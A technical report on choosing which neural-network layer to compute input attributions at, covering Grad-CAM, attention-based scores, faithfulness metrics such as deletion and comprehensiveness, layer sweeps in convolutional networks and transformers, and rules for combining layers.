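# Choosing Which Layer to Explain: One Selected Layer or a Combination of Layers

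## What an attribution at one layer says, and how its faithfulness is scored

An attribution is a set of scores that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For a sentence, the parts are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a photograph, they are pixels or regions, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the general case as a vector with one number per input feature, which divides credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used heat maps to find that an image classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. In their training images, which came from a search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they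 balanced the data, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

A neural network computes its output in a chain of layers, and one can compute an attribution at any of them. The scores often differ considerably between layers, so anyone who wants an explanation has to pick one layer or combine some or all of them. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They sort methods by five choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input against which a method measures contributions. The layer is not one of the five, but it also affects the result, so two people can run the same method on the same prediction at different layers and get different answers.

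### Layers, activations and attention

Each layer of a network turns one array of numbers into another, called the layer's activations, which becomes the input to the next layer. The gradient of the network's output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every layer, so computing attributions at many depths takes little computation.

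A position is one location in a layer's output. In a convolutional network, for years the standard design for image classifiers, a layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, and a position is one cell of the grid. Each cell depends on a small neighbourhood of cells in the layer below, so the patch of the image that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, grows with depth. In a transformer, the design used in current language models, each token has its own position, which holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

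A transformer moves content between positions through self-attention. For each position, the layer computes a positive weight for every position in the sequence, and these weights add up to one. The output at that position is the weighted average of the (linearly transformed) vectors at all positions. Content can pass between any two positions in a single step, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues explain in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). A skip connection then adds the layer's input to its output, so that each position keeps a copy of what it held before. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also lists normalization, which rescales the vectors, and the multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms them further, as parts of a transformer block. In the standard design, both work on one position at a time, so only attention mixes content between positions.

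### Scores from a single layer

A single-layer attribution uses the activations, gradients or attention weights of one layer. Gradient times activation is the simplest widely applicable recipe. If position i holds activations hₖ(i), and y is the output under study (the score for "cat", say), then the credit of position i is

s(i) = Σₖ hₖ(i) · ∂y/∂hₖ(i)

If a position has two activations, 2 and 1, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, its credit is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. This is a first-order estimate of how much y would fall if both activations went to zero. The estimate is exact when everything after the layer is linear, but it can be badly off when the later layers are strongly nonlinear.

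Many researchers have instead used a layer's attention weights directly as scores. These weights describe how that layer mixed information from different positions, but they are computed without the output score, so they don't reflect what later layers did with the mixture.

For images the best-known single-layer method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Selvaraju and colleagues start from the score y for one class, before the step that turns scores into probabilities, and compute its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ in one convolutional layer. Averaging over the Z cells of a map gives one weight per map:

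αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

They then add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The result is a coarse grid of scores, which the user enlarges to the size of the image. For the last convolutional layer of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. When negative totals were not set to zero, the error rate of object boxes drawn from the maps rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, probably because negative cells tend to belong to other objects in the image.

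Unlike gradient times activation, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, so a map has the same weight everywhere in the image. Grad-CAM can therefore credit regions that could not have affected the score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built grids of four images, each with its own classifier output and no connection to the other three. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM still highlighted a butterfly in a part of the grid that could not have influenced the score being explained. The averaging would explain this, because when one part of the grid gives a feature map a high weight, every cell in which that map is active gets credit.

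The formula doesn't specify which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, and it became the default. They reasoned that deeper layers represent higher-level things, such as parts of objects, but that the fully connected layers after the convolutions lose all spatial information. The last convolutional layer should therefore offer the best compromise between meaning and location. They showed maps for the class "tiger cat" at different depths of AlexNet and VGG-16. The best-looking maps usually came from the deepest convolutional layer. Maps from shallower layers located the cat progressively worse, because cells there have smaller receptive fields and respond to local detail.

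This is fairly thin support for a default, because the comparison between layers rested on how the maps looked. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested numerically whether Grad-CAM reflects the model. Over 2,510 images, its maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the effect of masking patches of the image, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for three other methods. But this test compared methods without varying the layer. The choice of layer also limits the maps' resolution, and Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the 14 × 14 grid was too coarse for thin objects such as bicycles.

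### Mixed positions, and the part of the network left out

All these methods assign credit to positions. At the input, each position is one part of the input. In later layers, each position also contains information from other positions, so it no longer corresponds to a single part.

Brunner and colleagues measured the size of this effect in BERT, a language model with 12 layers. For each vector inside the model, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token and divided each gradient's size by the total, which gives each token a share of the vector. They did this for 408 texts with an average length of 58 tokens. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. Although most of a position's content came from other tokens, its own token usually remained the largest single contributor (in the last two layers,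 another token contributed more in 30% of cases). A simple linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search could still recover 93% of the tokens from the last layer's vectors. The shares are computed from gradients, so they are also an attribution, with the usual uncertainty.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, show how this affects scores. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model predicts from a special classification position, and they used that position's attention weights at each layer to score the tokens. They checked these scores with blank-out, which replaces each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measures the effect on the probability of the correct class. Over 2,000 test sentences, the average rank correlation between attention weights and blank-out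 effects was as follows.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The results varied widely around these averages and come from one small model on one task. Still, the same method was informative at layer 1 and nearly useless at layer 3. Abnar and Zuidema attribute this to vectors in higher layers all carrying similar information. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights in those layers were nearly uniform.

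One response is to trace the credit of positions back to the tokens. Suppose an attribution at layer 2 gives two positions credit of 0.9 and 0.1. If positions were tokens, token 1 would be nine times as important as token 2. But suppose that 60% of the content of position 1 came from token 1 and 40% from token 2, and that for position 2 the shares were 20% and 80%. Dividing each position's credit in proportion gives

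token 1: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

token 2: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44

Token 1 still comes first, but its lead has shrunk from a factor of nine to a factor of about 1.3.

Abnar and Zuidema estimate the shares from attention weights and assume that half of each position's content arrives through the skip connection. Under that rule, a single attention step would produce the shares in the example if position 1 had attention weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on position 2, and position 2 had weights of 0.4 on position 1 and 0.6 on itself. With several layers below, one multiplies the shares along each path from a token to a position and adds the products. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through such a sum for three tokens and two layers. The sum is also a rule for combining layers, as discussed later.

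The shares may be bad estimates, because a position with a large attention weight contributes little if its vector is small. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) cites a finding that for frequent tokens the sizes of the vectors correlate negatively with the attention weights. Even when the shares are right, credit need not follow them. If the layers above respond only to the part of position 1 that came from token 2, all of its 0.9 belongs to token 2, and the answer becomes (0.02, 0.98), which reverses the ranking. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of their many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* likewise notes that its terms for information flow refer to the approximation, and that the actual vectors inside the model may develop differently.

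Image models have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Stretching a 14 × 14 map over a photograph assigns each cell's credit to the part of the photograph directly beneath it, but the cell depends on a much wider area.

A single-layer attribution that uses gradients is also limited to explaining the computation after its layer. Rao and colleagues treat the network up to that layer as fixed preprocessing, whose output is the input to the part being explained. With Grad-CAM at its usual layer, all the convolutional layers count as preprocessing, so the explanation covers a small fraction of the network. Rao and colleagues call this a significantly easier task than explaining the whole network. They also expect deeper layers to give better-located maps because those layers detect higher-level features, so they see a possible trade-off between how much of the network an attribution explains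 and how well located its map is.

At the input, positions are not yet mixed, but one gradient has to approximate the entire network. Near the output, the gradient has to approximate only a few layers, but each position already contains information from others. Layers in between have both problems to some degree, and we apparently can't tell from the architecture alone which depth works best for a given model and method. Finding it requires defining "best" and measuring it.

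### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, may wrongly believe that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction.

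Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps people do their work does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

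Human-drawn boxes around objects have the same defect. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car photographed on a road. If the classifier recognized the car partly by the road, a faithful map should highlight the road, but a test against the car's outline would give that map a lower score. This matters for the default layer in Grad-CAM because "the best-looking map" and "the map that covers the cat" are both standards of plausibility.

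Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will diverge on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep showing that methods are not perfectly faithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. This question is useful for choosing among layers because one layer's explanation can be more faithful than another's even if neither is perfectly faithful.

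Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual proxies for faithfulness change the input and measure how the output changes. If the parts with the highest scores are important to the model, removing them should hurt the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, though they don't endorse that assumption.

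Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into two scores for images. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels in steps, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of the image removed. A lower score is better, because a good ranking makes the probability drop sharply early on. Here are two made-up rankings for the same image.

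| Share of image removed | Probability, ranking A | Probability, ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion score | 0.32 | 0.61 |

For ranking A the area is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.32, where each term in brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities. Ranking A scores much better because it puts the parts that the prediction depended on first. The score depends only on the order of the parts, so in the earlier example with two tokens, credits of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.56, 0.44) would get identical deletion scores because both put token 1 first.

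The insertion score instead starts from a degraded image, restores pixels from the highest-scored down, and again takes the area under the probability curve, where higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy because pixels restored onto a blank canvas can form misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that may look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. With the classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 on deletion and 0.677 on insertion, while their own method, RISE, scored 0.108 and 0.727. Differences between real methods can thus be much smaller than the one in the table above.

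For text the common pair is comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, define them as two differences. Write p(x) for the model's probability for its predicted class on the full input x, and r for the top-scored tokens:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

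High comprehensiveness is good because removing the chosen tokens lowered the probability a lot, and low sufficiency is good, despite its name, because the chosen tokens alone nearly preserved it. If the table above described a text, comprehensiveness for the top quarter of tokens under ranking A would be 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If that quarter alone gave a probability of 0.75, sufficiency would be 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Either score is negative when removing tokens makes the model more confident. To avoid dependence on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

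DeYoung and colleagues also report results for random scores, a baseline that any comparison of layers should probably include. On movie reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. Attention weights had 0.129 and 0.097, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses on altered copies of the input, had 0.187 and 0.093. Attention agreed more closely with the evidence that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. Attention was therefore more plausible than LIME but less faithful by both measures, though only slightly by sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that these are the best possible metrics, and all four scores have flaws that can favour one layer over another, which this report discusses after the comparisons.

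### Questions about a layer and questions about the model

Someone with a trained network and an attribution method can report the attribution from one layer, combine the attributions from all layers, or combine those from only some layers, such as the last few or the ones that scored well. The sensible choice depends first on what the person wants to know.

Some questions are about a particular layer. An engineer who plans to edit the activations at layer 6 needs to know which positions at that layer affect the output. The mixing is not a problem for her because she will edit the mixed vectors themselves, and the computation before layer 6 is irrelevant to her. Adding scores from layers 5 and 7 would answer a different question, and the sum might not have a clear meaning. Brunner and colleagues object to adding up the attention that a position receives across layers, because the position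 may hold a different mixture of inputs at each layer.

Other questions are about how the whole model uses its input, such as which words led to this answer or which part of the scan led to this diagnosis. These questions require scores for tokens or pixels. The scores can be computed from one layer, some layers or all layers, and the choice should be judged by how faithful the scores are. Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency suit this purpose because they remove and restore parts of the input. They would be a poor test of the engineer's attribution, which should be tested by changing the activations at layer 6 itself. Grad-CAM has features of both cases, because people usually read its map as showing what the model used in the picture, while its formula covers the cells of one layer and the computation that follows them.

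## Measuring every layer with the method held fixed

The architecture alone doesn't determine which depth works best, so the explainer has to measure it. A layer sweep runs the same attribution method at every layer, scores each result with the same metric, and plots the score against depth. This is a sensible first step for choosing either a single layer or a combination, because it helps identify which layers score well and which would mostly add noise when combined with others.

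### Running a layer sweep

An engineer comparing layers should change only the layer. If she explains the probability of "cat" at layer 5 and the score before the softmax at layer 12, she can't tell whether a difference comes from the layer or from the output. She should also use the same metric, including the same replacement for removed parts, and the same examples, since some inputs are easier to explain than others. With images, she must also enlarge the maps the same way for every layer, because smooth interpolation and hard-edged blocks produce different pixel rankings.

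Some settings can't stay the same at every layer. Rao and colleagues ran Occlusion, which slides a patch over the input and records the change in the output, at several depths. They used a patch 16 pixels wide on the image and one 5 cells wide on deeper maps, because those have far fewer cells. On one of their tests, the scores dropped slightly in later layers because the patch covered a larger share of the map and overlapped more with neighbouring regions. That drop reflects the patch and not the network, so changes in settings belong next to the curve of scores by layer.

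The sweep should start at the input and include random scores as a baseline. With gradient methods, most of the compute goes into evaluating the attributions. Computing deletion curves for 24 layers and 500 examples, with 20 removal steps each, takes 240,000 forward passes. A first sweep over every second layer would take half as many.

Reporting every layer's score, with the spread across examples, is better than reporting only the best layer's. If ten neighbouring layers score about the same, the choice among them hardly matters. If one layer scores far above both of its neighbours, the peak may well be noise, and testing on a second set of examples should show whether it is.

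### Image grids with known impossible attributions

The most thorough sweep of image classifiers is probably the one by Rao and colleagues. They measured where the attribution falls, and they built their images so that some locations are certainly wrong. Each test image is a 2 × 2 grid of photographs, 448 pixels wide, and the network had classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. For the class shown in one cell, the localization score is

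L = positive attribution inside the cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

Only positive attribution counts, so a map with 6 units of it inside the right cell and 2 elsewhere scores 0.75. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

In the simplest version, the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid at once, which makes a low score ambiguous. One grid had dogs of two breeds in opposite corners, and features of the second dog influenced the output for the first dog's breed. A map that highlighted both dogs would have been faithful but lost points.

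DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", removes this ambiguity. Grad-CAM highlighted the unconnected butterfly on this kind of grid. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. When a method explains one head's score, any credit it gives to the other three photographs is therefore a mistake. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the head used it. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the heads separate but passes the grid through the convolutional layers as one image, so a little information crosses the borders. Results on the two versions were similar.

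DiFull can detect only gross errors. A map may place all its attribution in the right cell and still highlight the wrong part of the photograph, so Rao and colleagues treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

### The same methods at the same depths

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and most gradient methods at the input, so comparing their results doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer. Rao and colleagues therefore ran every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, a scheme they call ML-Att. They computed 2,000 attributions per method for each test on the image classifiers VGG19 and ResNet152.

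Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, using rules that divide each unit's share among the units that fed into it.

| Method | Connected grid, input | Connected grid, last layer | Disconnected cells (DiFull) |
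|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation; Integrated Gradients | Near chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Near-perfect at every depth |
| Grad-CAM | Below chance | Good | Poor in early layers; also credits the repeated class at the last layer |
| Relevance propagation (one configuration) | High | High | Near-perfect at every depth |
| Occlusion | Mixed | Good | Good, slightly lower in later layers |
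| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

So much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over Integrated Gradients came from the choice of layer. At the last convolutional layer, the two scored similarly on connected grids, and Integrated Gradients scored higher on disconnected ones because it doesn't average the gradient over each feature map. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022), found that the gap also narrowed on two smaller networks, VGG11 and ResNet18.

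The gap remained for some methods. At the last layer of VGG19, the plain gradient still gave very noisy maps, and RISE and several relatives of Grad-CAM still located the target badly in around half of the grids. RISE hides random parts of the image, so pixels outside the right cell gain credit whenever they share a mask with pixels inside it, and changing the layer doesn't prevent this.

Rao and colleagues then tested attribution methods at every depth of seven convolutional networks. Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation improved steadily from the input to the last layer. Grad-CAM scored poorly at almost every depth and improved only near the last layer, so applying it a few layers before its default can lower its score a lot. Relevance propagation scored highly throughout.

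### Why the score rises with depth in convolutional networks

One reason is that features become more specific to a class in later layers. A Grad-CAM map can't locate a class more precisely than the feature maps it adds up. Early feature maps respond to edges of all kinds, and at the input Grad-CAM highlighted edges in all four cells, whatever the class.

Gradients also get noisier closer to the input. At the input itself, gradient times activation and Integrated Gradients were nearly as likely to place positive credit outside the right cell as inside it. Neighbouring pixels often receive large contributions of opposite sign, and the localization score counts only the positive ones.

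The third reason is that deeper maps are coarser. Suppose the right cell has four pixels with contributions of +5, −3, +4 and −2, and another cell has +4, −5, +3 and −3. The localization score is 9 / (9 + 7) = 0.56. If we keep the same network and layer but lower the map's resolution by averaging neighbouring pairs, the right cell has +1 and +1, the other cell has −0.5 and 0, and the score rises to 1.

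Rao and colleagues tested this on real networks by blurring the input-level maps with a Gaussian kernel. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients at the input, blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide, scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients was explaining the whole network. With blurring, the two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same images, and the rank correlation between their localization scores rose from 0.30 without blurring to 0.78 with a kernel of 129 pixels. On DiFull the scores fell slightly, because blurring spreads some credit across the borders between cells.

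I think this is the study's most useful result for anyone reading a layer sweep. Much of the rise in the Integrated Gradients curve on VGG19 apparently came from noise at the input that a blur can remove. A fair sweep of image models should therefore include a version with every map blurred to roughly the resolution of the coarsest one.

Blurring doesn't always work well. On ResNet152, it raised the same correlation only from 0.16 to 0.48, and for gradient times activation only from 0.10 to 0.18 at best. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which centres the values entering a layer around zero. Centring makes the sign of a contribution more or less arbitrary, so adding up neighbouring contributions no longer gives a meaningful total. As support, they found that blurring also failed to improve gradient times activation on a VGG19 with batch normalization.

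The flat, high curve of relevance propagation needs a different explanation. Its parameter γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Localization was poor with γ at 0.01 or below, particularly at the input, but good at every depth with γ at 0.25 or with positive contributions only. Rao and colleagues argue that suppressing negative contributions preserves the last layer's signs back to the input, so the input-level map largely inherits that layer's localization. The map would then reflect less of the early computation than its position suggests. They also constructed a network that computes the same function, but in which relevance propagation moves nearly all the credit into the disconnected cells.

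Their results point to the trade-off they expected between covering more of the network and locating the target well, and they leave the choice of layer to the user's preference.

### Layer sweeps in transformers

A transformer keeps one position per token at every layer, so its maps do not get coarser with depth. Scores still change with depth, partly because positions mix information from different tokens. Abnar and Zuidema saw such a change when they compared raw attention with blank-out scores at each layer, and they repeated the comparison with input gradients as the reference.

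| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with input gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The dip in the middle remains, but layer 6 now scores nearly as high as layer 1, whereas with blank-out it scored less than half as high. The pattern also didn't hold for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, when it was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its correlations with input gradients were low at all four layers tested, between 0.08 and 0.12.

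Raw attention can also peak at particular layers in ways that have no effect on the output. When a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), many sets of attention weights produce the same output. Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and the sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12 disappeared.

Depth also matters because later layers prepare the answer to a specific task. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) used sentences in which one known word determines the form of the verb. For example, "sister" in "The sister of doctors writes" requires "writes", not "write". They hid the verb and took the vector at every other position in a given layer of the language model RoBERTa. They then applied the model's output head, which normally turns the final vector into word probabilities, to each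 of these vectors. Each token's score is the probability of the correct verb at its position, multiplied by the length of the token's input vector.

The scores for the correct verb agreed better with the known evidence in deeper layers, while the scores for the incorrect verb agreed less well. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to vectors moving towards the correct verb as they take in more context from the evidence word. Their scores gave the evidence more weight than those from three methods designed for transformers at almost all layers.

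The length of the input vector alone, with no layer involved, gave an average precision (a measure of how near the top the evidence ranks) of 0.35, so the baseline for that curve is well above zero. The output head is trained on the last layer, so a low score in an early layer may only mean that the vector is not yet in a form the head can use.

The choice of target output also mattered. When Abbasi and colleagues scored positions by the probability of the word "plural" instead of the verb, average precision at layer 7 was 0.50, better than every other method in the experiment. They suspect this is because all the sentences tested agreement in number. A sweep that let the target vary between layers would mix this effect with the effect of depth.

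### Which layers distort relevance on its way back

Attributions passed backwards through a transformer pick up errors, and some layers add more than others. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) looked for those layers in 12-layer BERT models that classify sentiment. Its reference was leave-one-out, which works like blank-out but masks each token instead of replacing it.

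You et al. compared two versions of relevance propagation. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance at each attention step back through the attention weights, and so through the softmax that produced them. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the vectors being averaged. They started from AttnLRP and switched to the CP-LRP treatment at one layer, at the first few or at the last few. This resembles a layer sweep, except that the attribution always ends at the input tokens and only the rule at each layer varies.

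Besides the correlation with leave-one-out, they computed a removal score, which is the gap between the model's output when tokens are removed from least to most relevant and its output when the order is reversed. Higher is better for both measures. SST consists of short sentences from film reviews, and IMDB consists of full reviews.

| Layers treated as in CP-LRP | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
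|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11 only | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 6.55 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the gain in correlation came from layers 7 to 12. You et al. link this to flatter attention in several middle and late layers. The softmax rule relies on a local slope, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token when the values entering the softmax are large but similar and the attention weights are nearly equal. An attribution computed at a late layer would avoid most of these errors, but it would start from positions that already contain a lot of information from other tokens.

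The best layers to change depend on the metric. On SST, changing layers 7 to 12 gave the best correlation in the experiment but a lower removal score than changing nothing. On IMDB, layer 11 was the worst single layer to change by correlation and the best by removal. Some of the difference on IMDB may come from the set-up, since the removal score there used blocks of 16 tokens and leave-one-out used single tokens. But leave-one-out had a lower removal score than AttnLRP on both datasets (0.78 against 0.83 and 3.14 against 6.36), so we can't simply treat one metric as correct and the other as noise.

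### Sweeps on large language models

Most of these results come from models that are small by current standards. In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) measured attention by layer in six larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The models answered questions about a passage in which some sentences held the evidence. For each layer, Liu and colleagues took the attention weights as the model produced the first token of its answer, and compared attention per token on the evidence with the average for the passage.

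Deeper layers attended much more to the evidence in all three families. In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the upper layers were instead near-uniform, but the two sweeps measured different things. The first measured agreement with sentences that people consider relevant, which is a form of plausibility, while Abnar and Zuidema's relied on blank-out, which tests what the model used.

The deeper layers attended to the evidence even when the model's answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues then averaged attention over the last half of the layers, put text markers around the highest-scoring sentences, and asked the question again. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the whole passage as important raised it only to 60.7%. The attention scores had therefore identified sentences that the model could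 have used better than it did, so it is doubtful that they explain the original answer, even though they are a good guide to the evidence.

The curves also differ between model families. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports layer-by-layer scores for a related question, whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score differed by up to 0.3 between adjacent layers, with no clear trend, so two teams that picked neighbouring layers could report quite different results for the same model. The Qwen3 models were the most stable but had dips between the early and middle layers, and larger models' curves differed in shape as well as height.

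### High scores and the place where the decision happens

A sweep scores the map of the input produced at each layer. The map can be good at a layer because positions there are still close to single tokens, or because few layers remain for the gradient to approximate. Neither reason has much to do with how much that layer contributes to the answer, so the peak of a sweep doesn't necessarily show where the model makes its decision.

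A different calculation addresses that question more directly. *IG-Lens* (2026) splits the probability of an output token across layers. It applies the output head to the vector h at one position after each chosen layer, which gives a probability f(h), and credits each layer with the change:

contribution of layer j = f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

If the probability is 0.05 at the baseline and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 after each of three layers, the layers contribute 0.05, 0.50 and 0.30, which add up to the total rise of 0.85. The second layer contributes the most, but an attribution to input tokens could score best when computed at the first. The calculation also gives almost no credit to a layer that retrieves a crucial fact in a form the output head can't yet use, and nearly all of it to the later layer that converts the fact.

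Gradients may also mislead about which layers matter. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers on two small algorithmic tasks and compared each component's gradient score with the damage from removing it. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence but only 0.27 for sorting one, and it was negative in some training runs. Gradient scores were systematically too high for components in early layers and too low for components in late ones. Ye attributes this to redundancy. Removing one overvalued early component did little, but removing them together did 14 times the damage that the individual results predicted. These are toy tasks, so the size of the error may not carry over to language models, but the same test applies to them. Anyone who claims that a decision happens at a particular layer should test the claim by intervening on that layer.

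The peak layer can differ even within one study. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds up the attribution scores of each layer's components in fine-tuned models, both for a decision task and for a task in which the models report on themselves. The total peaked at layer 38 on both tasks for models classed as faithful, but for those classed as unfaithful it peaked at layer 38 on the self-reports and layer 49 on the decisions. A layer chosen for one task or one fine-tuned version of a model may therefore be wrong for another, so it is safer to repeat the sweep than to reuse the earlier choice.

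## Rules for combining layers

A layer sweep produces one attribution per layer, and merging them into one requires a rule. Each rule depends on an assumption about how the layers relate. Averaging suits layers that give repeated, noisy estimates of the same quantity. Adding suits layers that each account for a separate part of the output, and multiplying suits layers that describe successive steps in mixing tokens. A rule that doesn't fit the attributions can change which token ranks highest.

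### Sums, maxima and ranks

Write sₗ(i) for the score of input part i at layer l, and L for the number of layers. The simplest rule is the sum:

S(i) = Σₗ sₗ(i)

The mean divides S(i) by L, which leaves the order of the parts unchanged. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, add Grad-CAM maps from several layers because the last layer's map lacks detail about location. They evaluate their maps against object outlines, so their results concern plausibility more than faithfulness.

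A sum treats a score of 3 as the same amount of importance at every layer. Gradients and activations can differ greatly in size between layers, so this is often false. Common remedies rescale each layer first or use only the order of its scores:

divide by the total: sₗ(i) / Σⱼ |sₗ(j)|

min-max scaling: (sₗ(i) − minⱼ sₗ(j)) / (maxⱼ sₗ(j) − minⱼ sₗ(j))

rank sum: Σₗ rankₗ(i), where the lowest score in a layer has rank 1

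maximum: maxₗ sₗ(i)

The normalised mean is calculated by dividing each layer's scores by their total, then averaging the results across layers. Suppose the scores for tokens A, B and C are (3, 2, 1) in the first layer, (3, 1, 2) in the second and (2, 1, 30) in the third.

| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 8 | 4 | 33 | C |
| Sum after dividing each layer by its total | 1.06 | 0.53 | 1.41 | C |
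| Sum after min-max scaling | 2.03 | 0.50 | 1.50 | A |
| Rank sum | 8 | 4 | 6 | A |
| Maximum of raw scores | 3 | 2 | 30 | C |

Dividing by the total doesn't help A, because it only corrects for a layer whose scores are all too large. The third layer's scores for A and B are ordinary, and C still has 91% of that layer's total after the division. Min-max scaling limits the third layer to the same range as the others, and ranks ignore the size of the gap. This is an improvement if C's score of 30 is an outlier, because A should then come first. If the model's answer really depends on C and only the third layer's attribution captures this, the scaling has discarded the most important number in the table. Removing A and C from the input one at a time would help show which is the case.

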